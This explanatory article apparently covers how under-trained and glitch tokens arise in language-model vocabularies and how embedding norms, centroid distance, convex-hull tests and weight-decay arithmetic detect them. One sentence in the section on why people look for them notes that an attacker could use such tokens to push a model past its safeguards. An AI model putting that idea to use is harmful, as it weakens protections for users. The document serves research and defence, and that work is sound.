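# Detecting Under-trained Tokens from Embedding and Unembedding Statistics

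## What is an under-trained token, and where in a model could it show?

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text that each have a number in a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a word, a fragment of a word, a single byte or a control symbol. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens before the model processes it. An under-trained token is one that is in the vocabulary but appeared very rarely in the model's training text. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, a paper on finding such tokens automatically, Land and Bartolo (2024) call a token "untrained" only when they have clear grounds to think it never occurred in training.

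The best-known case is " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with the leading space), a Reddit username that is a single token in the 50,257-token vocabulary shared by OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. In February 2023, people found that OpenAI's models could not repeat it. According to posts archived as *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 very reliably output "distribute" instead, text-davinci-002 output "disperse", and code-davinci-002 often output either word. One poster was using the wrong answers to work out which models were related. Copying a short string is one of the easiest tasks for such a model, so the failure suggested that something was odd about the token itself. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) report finding such tokens in January 2023, near the middle of the space in which models represent their vocabulary.

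### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) (Sun, Yang and colleagues, *LiteToken*, 2026). BPE starts from single characters or bytes. It counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a collection of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

An invented collection of 17 words contains "karp" ten times, "art" four times and "carp" three times. Five merges turn each word into a single token.

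| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + r | 17 | ar |
| 2 | ar + p | 13 | arp |
| 3 | k + arp | 10 | karp |
| 4 | ar + t | 4 | art |
| 5 | c + arp | 3 | carp |

The tokens "ar" and "arp" were necessary intermediate steps toward longer tokens. After step 5, neither occurs in the collection because every instance has been merged into a longer token, but both remain in the vocabulary. The single letters no longer occur either, but the tokenizer needs them to spell words that are not in the collection. A standard BPE tokenizer applies its merges to new text in the order it learned them, so this one would split "tarp" into "t" and "arp". The token "arp" can therefore still appear, but only in text that differs from the collection.

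Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *BPE Gets Picky*, give "entucky" as an example. The merges that build "Kentucky" pass through it, and afterwards it hardly ever occurs outside the longer word. They measure how far a merge swallows a token with a ratio called intersection over self:

$$\text{IoS}(s) = \frac{N(st)}{N(s)}$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are the two tokens being merged, $N(st)$ is the number of times they occur side by side, and $N(s)$ is the total number of times $s$ occurs just before the merge. For $t$, the divisor is $N(t)$. The ratio for "arp" is 10/13 (about 0.77) at step 3 and 3/3 = 1 at step 5. Ordinary BPE never deletes tokens, but the modified version that Chizhov and colleagues propose deletes a token once its ratio reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would keep "arp" at step 3, when it is still needed to form "carp", and delete it at step 5.

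Leftovers are common. In six widely used tokenizers, Sun and colleagues classified between 4% and 10% of the tokens made of plain Latin characters as leftovers, with " includ" and " tremend" as typical examples. They counted on an English web corpus and used different cut-offs for different kinds of tokenizer, so the percentages are only rough estimates.

The forum post *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* examines one such fragment, " practition", which has its own number in GPT-2's vocabulary beside " practitioner" and " practitioners". In OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training text, the post's author found only 13 examples of the fragment, mostly misspellings, forms of "practitioning" and words broken across lines. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits the misspelling " practitionerr" into " practition" and "err". GPT-2 numbers its merged tokens in the order in which BPE made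 them. Since "err" is number 8056 and " practitioner" is number 32110, the merge that makes "err" runs first and uses the "er" needed to make " practitioner".

### Two collections of text

Some under-trained tokens would exist even if the tokenizer and model had been trained on the same text, but usually they have not. Land and Bartolo explain that developers train the tokenizer separately, on a smaller dataset that ideally represents the model's training text but may not. A string that is frequent in the tokenizer's dataset gets a token in the vocabulary, even if it does not appear in the model's training data.

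That is the likely history of the Reddit names. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces several of them to r/counting, a forum whose members post ever larger whole numbers. One is TheNitromeFan, who appears on the forum's leaderboard of most active members. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* gives the token numbers and OpenWebText counts: "Nitrome" is 42066 with a count of 8, " TheNitrome" is 42089 with 0, and " TheNitromeFan" is 42090, also with 0. Both causes apply to these tokens. The full name became a token because it was common in the text used to build the tokenizer. The fragment " TheNitrome" became a token only because BPE formed it one merge before the full name, and it would have been rare as a token even in a training text that mentioned TheNitromeFan constantly. Since OpenWebText is a re-creation of GPT-2's training text, a count of zero is strong evidence that a token was rare in the original,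 but not proof that it was absent.

Whether a token is under-trained depends on the model as well as the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, two models from other developers that reuse GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2 itself. They suspect that the later models' training text differed more from the text used to train the tokenizer than GPT-2's did.

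### The two matrices

A neural network computes with vectors, so each token number has to become a list of numerical values. The input embedding, written E_in, is a matrix with one row per token, and that row is what the model receives when it reads the token. Real rows hold hundreds or thousands of values. Two are enough to show the geometry. Suppose that E_in has these invented rows:

- " cat": (3, 4)
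- " dog": (4, 3)
- " SolidGoldMagikarp": (0.3, 0.4)

The norm of a row is its Euclidean length. For " cat" it is √(3² + 4²) = 5, for " dog" also 5, and for " SolidGoldMagikarp" 0.5. The centroid is the mean of all the rows, here about (2.43, 2.47). The rows for " cat" and " dog" lie about 1.6 and 1.7 from it, and the row for " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies 3.0 away. A row near the origin can therefore be the farthest from the centroid, though the two kinds of closeness are easy to confuse.

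Cosine distance ignores length and compares directions:

$$1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The dot product $a \cdot b$ multiplies the vectors value by value and adds up the results. Perpendicular vectors have a cosine distance of 1, and opposite vectors have a distance of 2. The distance between " cat" and " dog" is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Between " cat" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" it is 1 − 2.5/2.5 = 0, because the two rows point the same way, although one is ten times as long as the other. In this example, the norm alone would be enough to identify the odd row, but cosine distance from " cat" would miss it.

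The second place to look is at the other end of the network. After its last layer the model holds a vector called the final hidden state. The output embedding, or unembedding, written E_out, again has one row per token, and the dot product of that row with the hidden state is the token's logit, its raw score as the next token. (Many models add nothing else; a few add a constant per token.) Let the hidden state be (2, 0) and the rows of E_out be (2, 1) for " cat", (1, 2) for " dog" and (−1, −1) for " SolidGoldMagikarp". The logits are 4, 2 and −2. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the sum:

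$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

That gives probabilities of about 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%. With a row of (−1, −1), the third token has a negative logit for every hidden state whose two values are positive. If the model's hidden states mostly lie in that region, the model will hardly ever produce the token, whatever the prompt. If the row is removed, the model can't produce the token at all, and Sun and colleagues use this to keep leftover tokens out of a model's output.

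The toy model is untied, so its two matrices have different values. A tied model uses one matrix both to read tokens and to score them. If its row for " cat" is (2, 1), it uses (2, 1) for both. Among the models that Land and Bartolo examined, GPT-2, Gemma and Command R tie their embeddings, while Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen1.5 do not. Tying matters because input and output rows are trained differently. Every output row affects the prediction at every training step, even when its token is absent from the text, whereas an untied model uses an input row only when its token occurs. A rare token can therefore leave one trace in E_in and another in E_out, while in a tied model any trace is in the single shared row.

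### Rarely seen, unreachable, misbehaving

A token is under-trained if it occurred rarely or never in the training text. This property is often confused with two others, and each of the three needs a separate test. One is whether the tokenizer can produce the token from ordinary text. The other is whether the token makes a model's output abnormal, and tokens that do this are called glitch tokens.

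Land and Bartolo test reachability by turning a token into its string, tokenizing the string and checking whether the same number comes back. Leftover fragments generally pass. For example, "arp" comes back as "arp". Failures usually come from configuration errors or from conflicts between learned and manually added tokens. The check does not work for tokens that contain only some of a character's bytes, because they have no valid string.

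An unreachable token is often untrained, but not always. In Command R, Land and Bartolo found over 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens that were clearly untrained, judging by their weights. The OLMo models' tokenizer has over 200 unreachable tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks, but many of these did occur in the training data. This is partly because the tokenizer software changed, so the tokenizer that prepared the training text behaved differently from the one people ran afterwards.

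Rarity and misbehaviour are more closely related, though still imperfectly. *Glitch token catalog* ranks GPT-2's tokens by the number of OpenWebText files that contain them. Most of the rarest tokens its author tried acted as glitch tokens, and most documented glitch tokens were rare. Small differences in frequency are not enough to tell whether a particular token will misbehave. In *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, "ortunately", with a count of 14, behaved like a glitch token, and " volunte", with a count of 34, did not.

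A list of glitch tokens for one model is a poor guide to another, even within the same family. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), which sorts these tokens by the kind of faulty behaviour they cause, compared Llama 2 models of different sizes that share a tokenizer. The models had 1,070 glitch tokens in common, an overlap of only about 34%.

The literature uses the word "glitch" loosely. *MUTANT* (2025), on the design of multilingual tokenizers, applies it to tokens whose vectors lie close to those of dummy tokens that never occurred in training. This closeness is evidence that the tokens were under-trained, but a model might still repeat every one of them correctly.

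### Why anyone looks for them

Under-trained tokens waste parameters, and this is the easiest of their problems to quantify. Each token takes up a row in E_in and, in an untied model, another in E_out. Sun and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the vocabulary is useless, a Qwen-style model with 0.6 billion parameters wastes 2.6% of them, and one with 32 billion wastes 0.5%. Replacing the useless tokens with ones that encode ordinary text more compactly would also reduce the compute needed to run the model.

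Wrong outputs are a more practical worry. In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, Willison reports that GPT-4 read that string, a single token and probably part of another r/counting username, as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Land and Bartolo point out that models increasingly retrieve and process outside data, and that a stray string of this kind in the data could break an application. An attacker could also use one to push a model beyond its training and past its safeguards. Sun and colleagues tested the effect on ordinary questions by altering 10,000 quiz questions so that each contained a leftover token, for instance by writing "asssembly", which splits into "ass" and "sembly". Qwen-3-8B's score fell by 1.78 points on a scale of 100, compared with 0.82 when the leftover tokens were removed from the tokenizer. The effect is therefore small, at least for a single leftover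 token in an otherwise normal question. Research on repair continues, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes to deal with glitch tokens by retokenizing locally, without changing the model's weights.

A tokenizer's vocabulary also gives clues about its training data, which developers seldom publish. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traced odd GPT-2 tokens to the back end of an online shop, Minecraft log files and files from the game Kerbal Space Program, all of which must have been common in that data. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses the ordered list of merges as evidence of what a tokenizer was trained on, but had to discard the first 1,395 merges in Gemma's list, which were runs of line breaks, tabs and spaces that someone had apparently added by hand. Some strange tokens come from ordinary words. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* concluded that the origin of " practition" would probably remain a mystery,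 but the token turned out to come from "practitioner".

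## How did clustering near the embedding centroid expose these tokens in 2023?

Rumbelow and Watkins came across the odd tokens while developing a way to find prompts that make a model produce a chosen output. Their method gradually adjusts the model's input vectors until that output becomes likely. The adjusted vectors have to end up close to those of real tokens, since otherwise nobody could type the prompt. They therefore looked at where the vectors of real tokens lie.

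They ran k-means clustering on the 50,257 token vectors of GPT-2 and of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. K-means sorts points into a chosen number of groups, k:

1. Pick k starting centres at random.
2. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

Many of the groups contained related tokens, and the groups came out much the same from different random starts. To interpret each group, Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest its centre. Often this was an unrelated control character or a string such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" or "cloneembedreportprint". The same handful of tokens came up in run after run, and they rarely belonged to the groups whose centres they were nearest to. This is possible because k-means puts each token in only one group,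 while a single token can be the nearest one to the centres of many groups.

### Small norms or a central position?

Their second guess, that these tokens lay nearest the centroid of the whole vocabulary, was right for GPT-2 small and GPT-J. They had first guessed, wrongly, that the tokens had the smallest norms, which would put them nearest the origin. The two guesses differ because the centroid is not at the origin. In GPT-2 small, a search for small norms would have returned some of the most common words in English. According to *Traveling Words* (2023), a geometric study of that model, "for", "an", "on" and "in" have the lowest norms, while "SPONSORED" and "soDeliveryDate" have the highest.

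Rumbelow and Watkins published distances that show how much the pattern varies. Each model has its own scale, so a distance is informative only when compared with the mean for the same model.

| Model | Mean distance from centroid | Among the closest | Among the farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1.003 | " attRot" 0.062, " SolidGoldMagikarp" 0.063, "embedreportprint" 0.063 | "gif" 1.226, "kids" 1.203 |
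| GPT-2 small | 3.391 | " externalToEVA" 1.531, "quickShip" 1.535, " TheNitrome" 1.536 | "SPONSORED" 5.569, "soDeliveryDate" 5.413, "inventoryQuantity" 5.228 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.838 | "'re" 1.099, " It" 1.106, " That" 1.128 | "rawdownload" 3.340, "embedreportprint" 3.329, " TheNitrome" 3.324 |

The pattern is clearest in GPT-J, where the distance of " SolidGoldMagikarp" from the centroid is about 6% of the mean. Rumbelow and Watkins left 143 padding tokens out of their GPT-J lists because they exist only to round the vocabulary up to 50,400. Later indicators use the rows of such padding tokens as a reference for untrained tokens.

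In GPT-2 small, the tokens closest to the centroid are still 45% of the mean distance away from it. Of the 21 closest, 18 are control characters or single bytes. The farthest tokens also include odd ones, such as "soDeliveryDate" and "inventoryQuantity", which look like field names from shop software and appear among word endings such as "theless" and "terday". Anyone who checked only the tokens near the centroid would have missed them.

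GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, reverses the pattern. The tokens closest to its centroid are common words and punctuation, and the farthest are the odd strings and control characters. " TheNitrome" is among the closest tokens in GPT-2 small and among the farthest in GPT-2 XL, although the two models share a developer and a vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the rows of rarely seen tokens might stay near their random starting values, which could differ between models. Whether the rows stay there depends on how training treats unused rows, which differs between tied and untied models.

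### Hubness

Readers of the posts suggested a more ordinary explanation for the k-means results, called hubness. In data with many dimensions, a few points tend to be among the nearest neighbours of a very large number of others. This is not specific to language models. One reader recalled a music-retrieval study in which researchers struggled to understand why a Joni Mitchell track, "Don Juan's Reckless Daughter", kept coming up as a match.

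A short calculation shows why central points become hubs. Measure every vector from the centroid, so that the vectors $y_1, \dots, y_N$ of the whole vocabulary average to zero. For any token $x$ in the vocabulary:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\|x-y_j\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\|y_j\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every token, so the closer a token is to the centroid, the closer it is on average to the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose ordinary GPT-J tokens all lie about 1.003 from the centroid. The typical distance between two of them is √(1.006 + 1.006), or about 1.42, while the typical distance from " SolidGoldMagikarp" to an ordinary token is √(0.004 + 1.006), or about 1.00. With thousands of dimensions, most distances are close to the typical one, so " SolidGoldMagikarp" will be nearer to each of two ordinary tokens than they are to each other, unless those two are closely related.

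The effect is even stronger for the centre of a k-means group. The centre is the mean of many vectors whose individual differences partly cancel, so it is closer to the overall centroid than its members typically are. A token at the centroid can then be closer to the group's centre than any member of the group is.

Hubness explains why the same tokens appear beside so many groups, but not how they came to be near the centroid or why a model fails to repeat them. It also does not fit GPT-2 XL, where, by the same formula, the odd tokens are on average the farthest from all other tokens.

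### From a handful of tokens to a list of 133

Rumbelow and Watkins found little about the strings by searching the web, so they asked ChatGPT about them. Its failures showed that the tokens had odd effects on model behavior as well as odd positions in embedding space. The GPT-3 models behaved most strangely, but OpenAI had not published their token vectors, so Rumbelow and Watkins looked for more such tokens in those models by using prompts instead of measuring distances.

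They asked davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. They set the temperature to 0, so the model should always have output its highest-scoring token. Automatic matching removed the tokens that the model repeated correctly and left a few thousand. They then asked ChatGPT to copy these out in lists of 50, which cut the number of suspect tokens to 374.

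Finally, Rumbelow and Watkins sorted the 374 tokens by hand. They judged 133 to be "truly weird", by a working definition they called fuzzy, and the other 241 "merely confused". The "merely confused" tokens are mostly word fragments that seldom stand alone. For example, ChatGPT turned "bsite" into "website" and "ysics" into "physics", but could produce the fragments after further prompting. The "truly weird" tokens made ChatGPT stall or output an unrelated word, or made davinci-instruct-beta write something insulting or bizarre.

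Even at temperature 0, the same prompt could give different results. When asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", davinci-instruct-beta wrote "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the highest logits were so close that rounding errors determined which token was chosen. They also estimated that about 15% of several thousand completions contained " newcom", a token that the models repeat without difficulty. GPT-2 and GPT-J did not do this. They suspected that " newcom" had a special position among GPT-3's vectors, but could not check because they did not have the vectors.

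The list, which was based on the models' behaviour, later grew to 141 tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of them never occur in a nine-billion-token copy of OpenWebText. By 14 February 2023 ChatGPT could repeat the tokens, apparently because OpenAI had patched it, but the GPT-3 models available to developers still could not.

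### Does a central position make a token hard to repeat?

GPT-2 and GPT-J were not trained to follow instructions, so directly asking them to repeat a string almost never worked. Rumbelow and Watkins instead gave them a pattern to continue. Each prompt contained the strings "Turntable", " expectation" and "215", each followed by a copy of itself, and ended with the string to test. They tested 85 strange tokens and, for comparison, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

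| Model | Odd tokens repeated | Words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The comparison with nonsense strings is the most useful because it shows that unfamiliarity alone cannot explain GPT-J's failures: the model copied every nonsense string. A nonsense string normally splits into several short tokens that the model has seen many times, whereas each odd string is a single token that it has hardly seen.

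GPT-2 XL did much better on the odd tokens than GPT-J, although GPT-J has about four times as many parameters. GPT-2 XL is also the only one of the three models whose odd tokens lie far from the centroid, so Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that closeness to the centroid might inhibit repetition. The evidence is weak because there are only three models, which differ in size and training, and only GPT-J has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. A commenter on the post thought that these separate matrices would make GPT-J worse at repeating rarely seen tokens, which would explain its low score regardless of how close the tokens are to the centroid. A better test would check whether more central tokens fail more often within a single model. GPT-2 XL also failed on 42 of the 85 tokens, so a token can cause trouble without being near the centroid.

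The test also checks only the output string, so a model can pass by spelling out "EStreamFrame" from shorter tokens. Even the successes therefore do not show that a model can output these strings as single tokens.

### The convex-hull argument

A reader of the posts proposed a mathematical reason why a central token might be impossible to output. Each token's output row can be treated as a point, and the convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Logits are dot products with the hidden state, so the highest logit always belongs to a corner of the hull and never to a token inside it.

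Take three tokens with invented output rows A = (4, 0), B = (−2, 3) and C = (−2, −3). They form a triangle. A fourth token, P = (1, 0), lies inside it and is a weighted average of the corners:

$$P = 0.5A + 0.25B + 0.25C$$

P's logit is the same weighted average of the other three logits, whatever the hidden state. For the hidden state (1, 1), the logits of A, B and C are 4, 1 and −5, and P gets 2 + 0.25 − 1.25 = 1. For (−1, 1), they are −4, 5 and −1, and P gets −2 + 1.25 − 0.25 = −1. An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so some corner always scores at least as high as P. In general, if $e_0 = \sum_i a_i e_i$, with weights $a_i$ that are not negative and add up to 1, then for every hidden state $h$:

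$$h \cdot e_0 = \sum_i a_i\,(h \cdot e_i) \le \max_i\, (h \cdot e_i)$$

A model that always outputs the most probable token will never output such a token, though it still could if its output is sampled at random from the predicted probabilities.

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey had already proved in *Stolen Probability* (2020) that a word inside the hull can never be more probable than every word on it. They looked for such words in small language models whose vectors had 50 to 200 dimensions. In one family of models, the number of words they classed as interior fell from 6,155 at 50 dimensions to 2,064 at 200. Their search was approximate because the standard exact method was too slow above about ten dimensions, which also rules it out for GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional vectors.

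The reader who proposed the argument in 2023 met the same obstacle and tested it indirectly, by drawing three million random directions, treating each as a hidden state, and recording which GPT-J token scored highest. A token inside the hull can never score highest. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 never did, including 85 of the 133 "truly weird" ones, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp". So 64% of the weird tokens never scored highest, compared with 1% of the whole vocabulary. In a control run with random vectors in place of GPT-J's, every token scored highest at least 16 times.

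The other 48 weird tokens won at least once, so they cannot be inside the hull. The test also picked out many ordinary tokens. Of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are the digits, letters and punctuation marks of an American keyboard, 72 never won.

A token that never gets the highest logit in the random draws may still lie outside the hull. Subtracting the centroid from every row changes all the logits by the same amount, so only positions relative to the centroid affect the ranking. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector's typical component along a random direction is its length divided by √4096, which is 64. For an ordinary token at a distance of 1.0 from the centroid, this is about 0.016, and if the tokens are spread fairly evenly, the largest of the 50,257 components will be nearly 0.07. For " SolidGoldMagikarp" the typical component is 0.001, so it would almost never get the highest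 logit, even if its row were slightly outside the hull. The test is therefore largely another measurement of closeness to the centroid.

### An exact test, and the limits of the argument

*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) had already given an exact method for checking whether any hidden state makes a given token the top choice. The method starts with the token's own output row as the hidden state. If another token scores higher, it reflects the hidden state across the boundary where the two scores are equal, so that the tested token now scores higher than the other, and checks again. If 2,500 such steps don't find a suitable hidden state, it uses linear programming, which either finds one or proves that none exists.

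Grivas and colleagues tested the small version of GPT-2 and six other language models. For every token, they found a hidden state that would make it the top choice, usually at the first attempt. Thirteen of 143 translation models had tokens that could never be the top choice, mostly rare fragments and noise. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) used the same code on two more language models and found no such tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins found odd tokens near the centroid in the small version of GPT-2. Since every token in that model can be the top choice, its failures to repeat the odd ones must have another cause.

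The starting point of this search also works as a rough detector. Another reader of the 2023 posts used each GPT-2 small token's own embedding row as the hidden state and listed the tokens that some other token outscored. The list was very similar to the set of odd tokens. Other tokens easily outscore these ones, although each of them scores highest for some hidden state.

In GPT-2 XL, the hull argument fails because "rawdownload" is the token farthest from the centroid, and the farthest point is always a corner of the hull.

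GPT-J's embeddings are untied, so E_in and E_out are separate matrices. The argument concerns E_out, but the random-direction test used GPT-J's "token embeddings", which normally means E_in. If the test used E_in, even proof that " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies inside that hull would not show whether GPT-J can output it.

Some models add a constant, called a bias term, to each token's logit, and a large enough constant can give a token inside the hull the highest logit. If P in the example receives a constant of 10, its logit for the hidden state (1, 1) rises from 1 to 11, which is higher than A's 4. For the larger hidden state (10, 0), P's logit is 20 and A's is 40, so A is ahead again. As Grivas and colleagues explain, the size of the hidden states now matters as well as their direction. Demeter and colleagues had played down these constants because they were small in the model they examined,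 averaging −0.13 for interior words and 0.02 for the rest, but their theorem does not guarantee that they are small in other models.

GPT-2 has no free constants of this kind, but its final normalization layer adds the same fixed vector to every hidden state. The dot product of that vector with a token's row acts as a constant for the token. The weighted-average argument still holds because this constant is a dot product with the row, but the constant can put a token at a disadvantage in every context. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* finds that GPT-2 rows with larger norms, including those of many glitch tokens, tend to have more negative products with the fixed vector. In *Traveling Words*, adding these products to the norms moves common words and punctuation to the top of the ranking and uncommon bytes to the bottom. Such a disadvantage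 could keep a token out of the output almost completely, even if its row is at a corner of the hull.

### How good a detector is the centroid?

Searching near the centroid worked very well for discovering the problem. It needed only the model's weights, and it reduced 50,257 tokens to a list short enough to read. It would still be a good place to start with GPT-J.

The GPT-J rule of looking near the centroid does not transfer well to other models. In GPT-2 XL, it would select " It" and " That" and miss every odd token that Rumbelow and Watkins listed for that model. Checking both ends of the distance ranking would help, but in GPT-2 small the far end mixes odd tokens with ordinary word endings. The distances also provide no cutoff for suspicious tokens, and the list of 133 came from prompting the whole vocabulary and sorting the results by hand. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which proposes a search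 based on the model's uncertainty instead, similarly argues that detectors based on observed embedding patterns may not suit other architectures and can overlook new kinds of glitch token.

Later accounts have tended to omit the GPT-2 XL exception. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes the 2023 tokens as clustered near the centroid in GPT-2 and GPT-3. That is true of GPT-2 small, but in GPT-2 XL the tokens were far from the centroid. Rumbelow and Watkins had no GPT-3 embedding vectors, so they could not calculate a centroid for that model.

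## What does training do to the input row of a token that never appears?

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the rows of rarely seen tokens might stay near their random starting values. In an untied model, which uses separate matrices to read and score tokens, this is true under some training recipes, but under others the input row of a token that never appears shrinks almost to zero.

### Why only the starting value and weight decay matter

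Training proceeds in steps. At each step the model processes a batch of text, and the training software calculates the gradient of the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed. An optimizer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. For the input row $e_v$ of token $v$, the gradient is a sum over the positions where the token occurs:

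$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_v} = \sum_{t:\,x_t = v} \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $h_t$ is the vector that the model receives there. If the batch does not contain $v$, the sum has no terms and the gradient is exactly zero. A row of E_out still receives a gradient when its token is absent, because the softmax uses every token's logit at every position.

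The optimizer does not move the row either. Most language models are trained with some form of Adam, which keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square. The size of the update is the first average divided by the square root of the second. For a weight whose gradient has always been zero, both averages are zero. The divisor also includes a small constant, $\epsilon$, so the update is zero rather than undefined.

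That leaves the starting value and weight decay. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) introduced AdamW, a version of Adam that applies the decay separately from the gradient update. With learning rate $\eta_t$ at step $t$ and decay coefficient $\lambda$, AdamW multiplies an unseen row by $1 - \eta_t\lambda$. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, give the result after $T$ steps:

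$$\|e_v^{(T)}\| = \|e_v^{(0)}\| \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \eta_t\lambda) \approx \|e_v^{(0)}\|\, \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\Big)$$

The approximation works because $\eta_t\lambda$ is tiny. The final norm therefore depends on the sum of the learning rates over the whole run.

In an invented example, the row for " SolidGoldMagikarp" starts at (0.3, 0.4), with norm 0.5. With a weight decay of 0.1 and an unrealistically high learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the row by 0.99, which shrinks it without changing its direction. The row is (0.297, 0.396) after one step. Its norm is 0.18 after 100 steps and about 0.00002 after 1,000 steps.

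Liu and colleagues tested the formula on four small models, each with 500 vocabulary tokens that they kept out of the training text. In the untied model with weight decay, the unseen rows shrank by a factor that matched the prediction to five significant digits. The shrinkage was limited, with a factor of about 0.41, because the run lasted only 3,000 steps. In the models with tied embeddings or no decay on the embeddings, the unseen rows kept a normal size.

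### Why an L2 penalty would behave differently

L2 regularization, an older way to keep weights small, adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|e\|^2$ to the loss, which contributes $\lambda e$ to the gradient. With plain gradient descent this has the same effect as weight decay, but with momentum or Adam it does not, as *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes. Adam includes the penalty's gradient in its running averages and rescales it along with the rest of the gradient.

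What this would do to an unseen row follows from the update rule, though it is a derivation and not a measured result. The penalty is now the row's only source of gradient. For a single value $e_i$ in the row, the average gradient is about $\lambda e_i$, and the square root of the average square is about $\lambda |e_i|$. The update becomes:

$$e_i \leftarrow e_i - \eta\,\frac{\lambda e_i}{\lambda |e_i| + \epsilon} \approx e_i - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(e_i)$$

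The coefficient $\lambda$ cancels out, and each value moves toward zero by about one learning rate per step, whatever its size. At a learning rate of 0.0004, a value of 0.02 would reach zero in about 50 steps. AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1 would need about 17,300 steps to halve it.

The approximation breaks down near zero. The running averages lag behind the current value, so it overshoots zero and oscillates. The row would end up with a small norm, but that norm would depend on $\epsilon$ and the last few learning rates instead of the product above, and the row would lose its original direction. A detector can therefore use the AdamW formula only if the developers trained the model with AdamW.

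### OLMoE in numbers

OLMoE-1B-7B is a good test case because its developers published the training text as well as the weights. Its input and output embeddings are untied. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model trained on 5.133 trillion tokens in batches of 1,024 samples, or roughly 4.2 million tokens, which makes about 1.22 million steps. The peak learning rate was 0.0004 and the weight decay was 0.1, so a step at the peak rate shrinks an unseen row by 0.004%.

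The learning rate rose over the first 2,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. A cosine curve that ends at a tenth of its peak averages 55% of the peak. The summed decay would have been about 49 at a constant peak rate, so at 55% of that rate it would be about 27. Liu and colleagues put the sum at 26 to 27.

Muennighoff and colleagues drew the starting weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, cut off at ±0.06. A row has 2,048 values, so its norm starts at about 0.02 × √2048, or 0.9. The formula predicts a final norm between 0.9 × *e*⁻²⁷ and 0.9 × *e*⁻²⁶, which is 1.7 × 10⁻¹² to 4.6 × 10⁻¹².

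Liu and colleagues found 251 rows in the released model with norms below 10⁻⁶, their definition of "near-zero". Of these, 250 have norms between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², which implies a summed decay of 26.3.

The agreement is only approximate, since a small error in the sum changes the prediction a lot. The relative spread of the norms is better evidence because it does not depend on the learning-rate schedule. Decay multiplies every unseen row by the same factor, so the ratio of the norms' standard deviation to their mean should be the same at the end of training as at the start. This ratio is about 1.56% for random rows of 2,048 values and 1.59% for the 250 rows.

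Liu and colleagues also counted tokens in a 364-million-token sample drawn from all seven parts of the training text, and none of the 251 tokens occurred. Every token that did occur has a norm between 0.11 and 0.60, so the norms of the two groups differ by several orders of magnitude.

The sample alone could not show that the 251 tokens never occurred in training, because it amounts to only 0.007% of the tokens used. A token that occurred 10,000 times in training would have about an even chance of being absent from a random sample of that size. The main evidence that the 250 tokens are untrained is their norms, which match the formula's prediction for rows that never received an update.

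The remaining row has a norm of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, about 200,000 times as large as the others. Its token may have occurred, but only early in training. Adam rescales small gradients, so a single occurrence can considerably increase the norm of a near-zero row, which then decays again from the higher value. If the last occurrence left the row with a norm between 0.01 and 0.1, the formula gives an estimate of roughly a third to two-fifths of the way through training for that occurrence. A near-zero norm can therefore also mean that a token did appear in training, but not in the last few trillion tokens.

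### Developers apply weight decay in different ways

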